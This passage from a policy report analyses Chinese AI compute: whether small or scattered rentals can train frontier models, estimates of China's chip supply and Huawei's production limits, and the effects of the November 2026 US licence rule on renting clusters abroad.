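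These are single offers from before the November rule, so they are weak evidence. But a Chinese customer could apparently rent a few hundred older GPUs at roughly the world price in the same autumn that the newest servers became extremely expensive to buy. Sellers on Goofish ask about eight times the American price for a B300 server. The price and availability of small rentals are therefore a poor guide to whether a lab could get 10,000 GPUs in one place.

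### What small rentals do well

Most companies that use AI never train a large model. They build products around existing models, and sometimes fine-tune a model by training it a little further on their own examples. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that the November restrictions had hardly affected such firms. Few of them train their own models, and those that do "don't need very high-end computing power", he said in The Straits Times.

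Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens, then turned it into a chat model with another 14.8 billion. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so the second stage needed about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At the speed assumed above, one eight-GPU server with enough memory could do that in 23 days, but the first stage would take it nearly five years.

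Developers can cut the cost of fine-tuning further with LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, so the chips exchange fewer gradients. GMI Cloud recommends its cheaper PCIe servers for this kind of work, as well as for batch processing and serving models.

Small rentals also work for serving an open-weight model. Two H100s can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. If demand grows, the company can rent more servers, each with its own copy of the model, since each request needs only one server. The largest models do not fit on a single server, so inference on them also needs fast links between servers.

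Many experiments are also small. Researchers often test a new method on a small model first, or run the same test with dozens of different settings. These runs are independent, so the machines can be anywhere. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes how a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison cut AI training work into "small bites" and spread it over machines across the United States. This works only if no piece has to wait for another, which rules out the main training of a frontier model.

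### Reinforcement learning on scattered chips

After pre-training, in which a frontier model learns from large amounts of text, developers now often improve it with reinforcement learning, which uses chips differently. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training system adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Writing the answers is inference, and the servers that do it exchange little data with one another. Each sends back only text and scores, which are much smaller than gradients. The servers also need new copies of the model as it improves. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep working with a version that is two to five updates old while the next one arrives. No chip has to stop during the 112 seconds it takes to send a 140 GB copy over 10 Gbit/s Ethernet.

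According to Epoch AI, generating answers also takes more GPU-hours than updating the model, even though the updates need more calculation, because chips generating answers spend much of their time reading from memory. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by Prime Intellect, more than 800 scattered machines generated answers to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. They used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

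A lab with one modest cluster for the updates could therefore use rented chips in many places for most of its reinforcement learning, which is an exception to the rule that training needs a dedicated cluster. But INTELLECT-2 started from a model that Alibaba had already pre-trained, and that model was far smaller than a frontier model. Prime Intellect trained its larger follow-up, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting. Servers that generate answers from a much bigger model would each have to hold the whole model, which ordinary cloud machines with one or two GPUs could not do.

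### Training across distant sites

Researchers have also begun to pre-train models in several places at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that join a few of their own data centres from volunteers or small firms that pool their machines over the internet.

The large companies link buildings or data centres mainly to get round limits on power and space at a single site. Modern AI clusters typically have more than 100,000 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, and Google has introduced a network to run several buildings on a campus as one system. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with some 1,500 GPUs in each. Training ran at more than 96% of the speed of a single site. Links for this kind of work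 are much faster than an ordinary cloud connection. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, advertises a connection of 111.2 Tbit/s between two H200 clusters 52 miles apart, about 11,000 times the speed of 10 Gbit/s Ethernet. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, developers will probably build single sites that draw several gigawatts before they need to split a run over longer distances.

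A method called DiLoCo lets separate sites train a model together over slower links. Each site keeps a full copy of the model, trains it alone for many steps, then sends the others only the total change in its parameters. In early tests, the sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with a small loss of quality, so they needed about 1/500 as much bandwidth. Google DeepMind's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets a central program combine whatever updates have arrived, so one failed site does not stop the rest. Google DeepMind used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the model matched the quality of one trained in a single data centre.

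Public projects that train models over the internet have much less bandwidth. Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest such run so far. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained independently for 30 steps and then exchanged updates more than 146 times smaller than full gradients. With uploads of at most 110 Mbit/s, each exchange took about 70 seconds after 20 minutes of computation, so the GPUs were busy about 94% of the time. Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis, instead split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into stages, so that each consumer GPU held only one part. The 330 machines joined and left throughout the 40-day run, which reached 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

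| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 4 hours |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 2 hours |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 33 hours |

The last column uses the speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about a thousand times the training compute of Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B was broadly level with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, but did worse on some other tests. That is a good result for a run over the internet, but Llama 2 70B is several generations behind the frontier.

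The networks behind these projects are also small. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest, which trained Covenant-72B, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Lidin and colleagues report batch sizes and times that imply about a tenth of that speed. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 18 years at the higher speed and about 200 at the lower.

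Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet at frontier scale is probably technically feasible, but it doubts that the networks can collect enough chips. Internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, they would need five and a half years to catch up, and Epoch AI does not expect them to do so this decade. For comparison, it says that Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4.

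Scattered training also needs more compute, because copies of a model that train apart learn less from the same amount of calculation. By Epoch AI's reading of one set of experiments, going from one node to eight is like dividing the compute by about 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 nodes gives a factor of six. On the same curve, a lab that pooled 14 data centres with 750 H100s each would need about 1.7 times the compute of a single cluster, so a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 230 days instead of 138. With 1,250 separate eight-GPU servers, the factor would be about four, and the run would take 19 months. The 14 data centres look much more practical, but each would itself be a dedicated cluster with fast internal links and a contract for most of a year.

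## Estimates of how much compute China has

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that remote access to chips in other countries provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The rest, a little more than half, would come from chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that China made itself. The article does not explain the method or give an error range, though other analysts have published both for similar counts.

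### Counting chips by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It adds up four sources of compute, converting each chip to H100 equivalents by its peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
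| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented or used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Legal purchases are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. H20s make up nearly half of that line. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them, but each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic line. T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, has sold about 470,000 chips, but they add up to only 70,500 H100 equivalents.

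ChinaTalk used Monte Carlo simulations to estimate the number of smuggled and remote chips. The program picks a random value for each unknown from a range the analyst considers plausible, works out the total, and repeats this 200,000 times. The results depend heavily on those ranges. After news of one alleged $2.6 billion smuggling scheme, ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

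Two other figures are close to ChinaTalk's. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, independently estimated about 2.8 million by working backwards from the compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for its three sources inside China.

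Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling, and Epoch AI is unsure whether journalists and the authorities find 10% or 80% of all smuggling.

These counts share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure, and Epoch AI based part of its model on the same work. ChinaTalk also took most of its numbers for legal purchases and Huawei chips from Epoch AI.

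Epoch AI describes its smuggling estimate of 660,000 as roughly a third of China's compute, while the Institute for Progress puts the smuggled share at a fifth. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI leaves chips abroad out of China's total. If ChinaTalk's estimate of a million remote chips were added to that total, the smuggled share would fall to a little over a fifth.

Analysts disagree more about remote access. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that remote access adds nearly a third to the compute inside China, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 56%. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates that even a modest share of American cloud compute could add more than 60%. The amount of compute that Chinese developers could lose under the November 2026 rule therefore varies about twofold between estimates.

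### Comparison with American companies

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's share is higher if it includes chips abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100 equivalents is 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world.

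According to the subtitle of Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry, though the subtitle cites only "one estimate". If ChinaTalk's total is right, OpenAI would need about 2.8 million H100 equivalents to match it, more than four times what Epoch AI thinks xAI had at the end of 2025. That is possible, but hard to check from chip ownership records, since Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use.

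Single data centres are easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It relies on satellite images, including signs that cooling towers are running. The site grew from 19,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 would then have nearly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about 40% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

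### What limits Chinese chip production

An AI accelerator needs processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), fast memory and a package that joins them. The scarcest of these parts limits how many accelerators a company can finish.

SMIC makes most of Huawei's new dies. American rules keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. According to Epoch AI, its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced dies worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

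Large dies have the lowest yields, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would have a yield of only 12% on an 800 mm² die. The same formula gives about 18% for 665 mm² and 35% for 400 mm². Huawei's 910C had two dies of about 665 mm², many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Huawei switched to two dies of about 400 mm² for the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* noted that, according to Huawei's roadmap, the company's 2026 chip would be less powerful than the one before.

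The number of dies has been less of a problem. According to The Decoder, Huawei stockpiled 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite export controls and used them to keep production going in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity to replace them by the end of 2025.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the scarcest part. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to produce HBM3, a generation that South Korean suppliers started shipping in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable. If CXMT raised that to three-fifths, it would triple its supply without processing any more silicon. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows how few chips currently use Chinese HBM:

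| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips are nearly twice Huawei's 2025 output, but Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year. They amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will produce only 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, according to David Feith's testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, an American think-tank. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is at least twice as high, but both put Huawei's output at a few per cent of the American total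 or less.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. By then memory would be less scarce and the weakness of each chip would matter more. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be several times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's current total, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

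Packaging could become the next bottleneck. Each package needs thousands of tiny connections, and a failure at this stage wastes dies and memory that already worked. Epoch AI counts China's experienced packaging companies as a strength. But Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, due in 2028, and SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. If packaging or dies run short before memory does, Epoch AI's production estimates for the coming years will be too high.

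Software determines how much useful work a finished chip does. Demanding customers have tested Nvidia's CUDA for many more years than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. CANN could improve faster as more Chinese labs use it and report faults, and Huawei has published many of its components so that outside developers can fix them.

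### Market share and the H200

Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, roughly double its share two years earlier, according to Everbright Securities figures cited in Hindustan Times. The article does not specify whether this is a share of units or of money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that by the spring of 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI compute, measured by the chips' rated speed, because official Nvidia exports had paused.

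The Swiss bank UBS projects that domestic makers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. This is a forecast of market share, which can rise without any increase in total supply. For example, if China obtained 40 domestic and 60 foreign chips in 2025, then 60 domestic and 7 foreign chips in 2028, the domestic share would rise to about 90% while the number of new chips fell by a third. The projection's accuracy depends partly on how many foreign chips Washington and Beijing let in.

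The H200 shows how much Beijing's decisions matter. Washington eased its licensing in January, but months later the shipments were still held up while Beijing promoted domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion this year. Beijing also restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, after Washington allowed sales again.

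Rhodium Group dates the first H200 shipments to August 2026, but Hindustan Times reported after the November rule that China had in effect blocked the chips. Both can be right if Nvidia shipped chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland, and they stayed there, or if Beijing let a few buyers import some. Hindustan Times adds that a large number of H200s are said to be stockpiled in Hong Kong. It gives no figure but suggests that Beijing could release them gradually to ease the shortage.

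The H200 would be useful to Chinese labs. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H200's generation. A 950DT has about half the rated speed of an H200, so 120,000 H200s would add as much rated compute as all the 950DTs that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026.

Beijing has a reason to accept this, because domestic chipmakers need customers to pay for new factories and find faults in the chipmakers' software, and many of those customers would buy Nvidia if they could. But a lab with money to spend on H200s was short of chips in 2026 at least partly because of its own government. In the earlier model, K is the smaller of what Washington lets out and what Beijing lets in. Beijing's limit was tighter for the H200 for much of the year, while Washington's was tighter for newer chips such as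 the B300, so loosening either government's rules alone would have had a limited effect.

### Training on Chinese chips

Until recently, Chinese developers mostly trained their models on foreign chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024.

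The largest recent claim comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the training run would have taken about 10^25 FLOP.

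Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's H800. This rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests it was the Ascend 910B or a similar chip. Cunningham assumed that the chips did useful work at 30% of their peak speed, a rate Huawei has reported for a smaller run, and allowed for time lost to failures. On those assumptions, the run would take 50,000 chips about 33 days. At the H100 speed assumed earlier in this report, 10,000 H100s would finish the same work in about 29 days.

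Cunningham concludes that Meituan's account is technically feasible and internally consistent, but nobody outside the company can verify it. Meituan has not published the length of the run, the failure rate or how efficiently it used the chips. If the account is true, a Chinese company has kept a very large domestic cluster running long enough to train a big model. But the run was a fifth the size of the smaller example in the earlier table, and LongCat performs below the leading models.

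It is less clear how much DeepSeek's V4 depended on Chinese chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of the training. Huawei did not specify the stage of training in its statement, and Cunningham finds no proof that DeepSeek used the chips for pre-training, which needs the most compute. Ascend chips are better suited to generating answers during reinforcement learning. Cunningham says that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

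Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in five days. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat. The final run may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute, so Cunningham thinks a mostly domestic programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for much of a year. That is a sixth to a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

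### What chip counts leave out

Counting chips in H100 equivalents by peak speed hides large differences in quality. ChinaTalk says the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference because of its fast memory, although it counts as only 0.15 of one by peak speed. If each H20 counted as one H100 for serving models, ChinaTalk's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. Peak speed also overstates how well Chinese chips train models. A GB300's peak speed is about five times that of a 950DT, but Cunningham estimates that it trains models eight to ten times as fast. For inference, its advantage is only about three to one.

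The counts also include chips that add little or no usable compute. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, and it is unsure how many smuggled chips companies can use in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service them. It also doubts that Chinese labs can use chips abroad for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data to another country. One reader argued, more convincingly, that the heavy traffic in training stays inside the cluster, so a lab in Beijing can start and monitor a run in Malaysia without slowing it much. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

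A national total also doesn't show how many chips each lab has or how many it can use together. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese makers use different software and network connections, so companies can't easily combine them in a single training run. They can still use the smaller makers' chips for experiments and for serving models, which frees Huawei's Ascend chips for training. The biggest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate of remote compute is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. A larger figure for that cluster would raise China's total without giving DeepSeek or Z.ai any more chips.

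## Renting clusters abroad, and the November 2026 licence rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent large clusters of Nvidia chips in other countries, as long as someone else owned the chips. The rule of 19 November required a US licence for most of that supply. This is the closest thing to an experiment in this debate, because access to chips tightened suddenly while the labs' funds stayed roughly the same. The rule would hardly affect a lab that was already too short of money to rent chips abroad.

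### How the rentals worked

The earlier controls covered shipments of chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's former advice that a company renting out computing capacity was not sending the user any goods, software or technology, so the export rules did not apply. A lab in Beijing that logged in to a server in Malaysia received only the results.

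BIS seems to have thought it needed a new law to stop this. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring such rentals under export controls. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

The rentals carried some legal risk. According to Mondaq, BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons use. A foreign company that did such training could end up on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, if the model could support those uses. The warning did not ban ordinary commercial training, and Mint reported in January 2026 that people generally viewed the deals as legal.

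Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Mint called such arrangements circuitous and found that they typically left Chinese developers with fewer chips and more inconvenience than their well-funded American competitors.

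Chinese companies also had to wait for a foreign operator to obtain each new generation of chips. When Nvidia introduced its Rubin chips in January 2026, it named several American companies as customers but no Chinese AI developer. Chinese companies had already begun talks about renting Rubin chips in South-east Asia and the Middle East, after similar efforts to get Blackwell chips in 2025. Washington had just agreed to let them buy H200s, but people at Chinese technology companies told Mint that the H200 was no longer good enough for training the most advanced models.

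Rental prices also rose. The price of a B300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, went up 70%, from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports these figures, which come from an index by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity.

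Few public reports give the number of chips in a deal, but the price can be used to estimate it roughly. The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At $7.72 an hour, $150 million would rent about 2,200 B300s for a year or 740 for three years. Counting each B300 as 2.5 H100s, the 2,200 B300s could complete a training run the size of Meituan's LongCat 2.0 in less than two months. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the smaller frontier example used earlier, would take them about nine months. The deal could therefore have given Moonshot a serious training cluster, though not one that would match those of the leading American labs.

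### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November, days after Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal. The scandal drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating.

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. According to the text quoted by The National Law Review, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives or will give Chinese companies the use of more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips in question. BIS does not convert the limit into numbers of chips, but The National Law Review does.

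| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit is tighter for the newest chips. A B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, but if it does only about 2.5 times as much work, 223 B300s do the work of about 560 H100s.

The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent company is located. It also covers intermediaries, requiring a licence when a data centre's customer uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

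Suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre will not or cannot provide that information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. A data centre that already has its chips needs permission if it later starts serving Chinese clients above the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

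The rule is not a ban, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS decides on each application separately and could approve large rentals. Operators that were already serving Chinese clients above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, is exempt if the company reports it to BIS. That could help Alibaba's shopping sites or ByteDance's video apps, but the companies could not use the same chips to train language models.

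A second provision covers shipments, regardless of who the data centre's clients are. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. Together, the two provisions affect both regions where Chinese companies had hoped to rent Rubin chips.

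The licence rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the regulations control exports and chips there have not left the country. A Chinese lab could still rent them. King calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity would add more than 60% to China's compute. But the government could close this gap, and American providers may not want the business.

### Where the line falls between small and frontier use

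BIS says it is targeting data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute", as quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The next table shows how long various jobs would take on 750 H100s, just under the limit, assuming, as before, 400 trillion useful FLOP per second per chip.

| Job | Approximate FLOP | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Turning Covenant-72B into a chat model | 6 × 10^21 | 6 hours |
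| Pre-training Covenant-72B | 5 × 10^23 | 18 days |
| Pre-training LongCat 2.0 | 10^25 | 13 months |
| Smaller frontier run | 5 × 10^25 | 5.3 years |
| Larger frontier run | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |

Without a licence, a company can therefore adapt almost any open model and train a medium-sized model from scratch in a few weeks, but it cannot train one near the frontier. This fits Jia Zijian's remark that the new restrictions had hardly affected companies that build applications.

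Renting up to the limit costs about $18 million a year for 750 H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour each, or about $14 million a year for 223 B300s at $7.19 an hour each. The limit would have little direct effect on a lab that could never spend that much on one site, but it could greatly affect Moonshot, which had considered a $150 million deal.

A lab probably could not avoid the rule by splitting a large rental into smaller ones, because BIS adds together the chips at linked data centres. According to Katten, these include sites with only a digital connection if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a single system. A lab might rent just under 750 H100s at each of 14 data centres and train one model across all of them, which the earlier calculations suggested would take about 230 days for the smaller frontier run, but this would almost certainly link the sites.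 Reinforcement learning on scattered servers would probably link them too, because the servers all contribute to the same training run.

A lab could still use several unconnected sites for separate purposes, such as small experiments at one and a service for users at another. It is less clear how the limit applies when one data centre has many Chinese tenants. Katten refers to access by a single company, while Holland & Knight and The National Law Review refer to "companies". If BIS adds up all the tenants' use, a cloud provider with ten Chinese customers using 100 H100s each would need a licence, and even modest rentals could become harder to find.

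BIS also now reads one of its 2023 rules as covering any data centre whose main user is a Chinese company, with a threshold of 50% of use. On that reading, a small data centre used mostly by one Chinese lab might need a licence even if it stayed below 12 million TPP.

### The first weeks

The rule affected data centres quickly. Nvidia told the companies that build its servers to stop shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, the Financial Times reported on 26 November. Operators who wanted to apply for a licence did not know how, because BIS had set the 90-day deadline without publishing instructions, according to executives cited in The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Washington had also added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, to its trade blacklist on 24 November.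 Malaysia's investment agency was to tell data centres not to host or serve any of them, so Alibaba could not easily keep using Speedmatrix even with a licence for the chips.

Data centres across Asia began to offer their spare chips to American customers. Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, told Bloomberg that operators in the region that sold to Tencent and other Chinese companies now had excess capacity. His price index for the B300 had fallen by 7% since the end of October, to $7.19. Jain has a commercial interest, since his company wants to run a market in computing capacity. He also said that prices were already falling in October, before the scandal and the rule, so the rule probably did not cause all of the decline.

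The fall was also small, and at $7.19 a B300 still cost 58% more than a year before. If American buyers take up the spare chips at close to that price, Chinese labs may find few left to rent, even if BIS later grants licences generously.

Chinese companies have mostly described what they expect. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, according to Hindustan Times. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Wu's forecast covers a much longer period than the rule has existed, and it depends on demand as well as supply.

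A Reuters report in The Business Times gave more detail on two independent labs, citing only unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, the lab released a smaller model, GLM-5.4.

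Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months since July 2025. If it loses all its overseas capacity, it expects major releases to be twelve months or more apart, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. One source said the capacity available in China could not make up for the loss.

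That forecast gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot depends on chips abroad. If each model needs the same amount of compute, doubling the interval between models means losing half the compute. Overseas chips would then provide at least half of Moonshot's compute, while the Institute for Progress estimates that they provide nearly a quarter for China as a whole. The calculation is crude because the distillation crackdown has also slowed Moonshot, and a new model usually needs more compute than the one before.

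### Hyperscalers and independent labs

The hyperscalers have more time to adjust because the rule does not take away their stockpiles of Nvidia chips or their priority access to the best Chinese ones. Their other businesses also keep earning money if a model is late. Tencent is expected to spend much more on Chinese chips next year. Lau's warning suggests that Tencent's stockpile will reduce the rule's effect on the company but not eliminate it.

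The independent labs have neither large stockpiles of chips nor other income. Ivan Su of Morningstar sees an existential risk for them if they stall. That risk is financial, but here a loss of chips would trigger it. A lab whose next model is six months late has to pay its staff for those six months and then ask investors for more money on the strength of an older product. An investor in Shanghai told Hindustan Times that engineers might follow the computing power to other employers or countries, which would be hard to reverse even if the chips came back. The labs could also lose capacity at home if Tencent or Alibaba rents out fewer chips in China to make up for those it has lost abroad.

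### How good an experiment is it?

The rule is only weeks old, and existing rentals can continue until mid-February while operators apply for licences, so the largest effects should not have appeared yet. Tencent's slower training, Moonshot's longer interval and Z.ai's 2027 release are all forecasts. The firmer evidence so far is the spare capacity in Asian data centres and the halt in server shipments. These show that suppliers expect to lose Chinese customers who were able to pay, but they don't measure how much worse any model will be.

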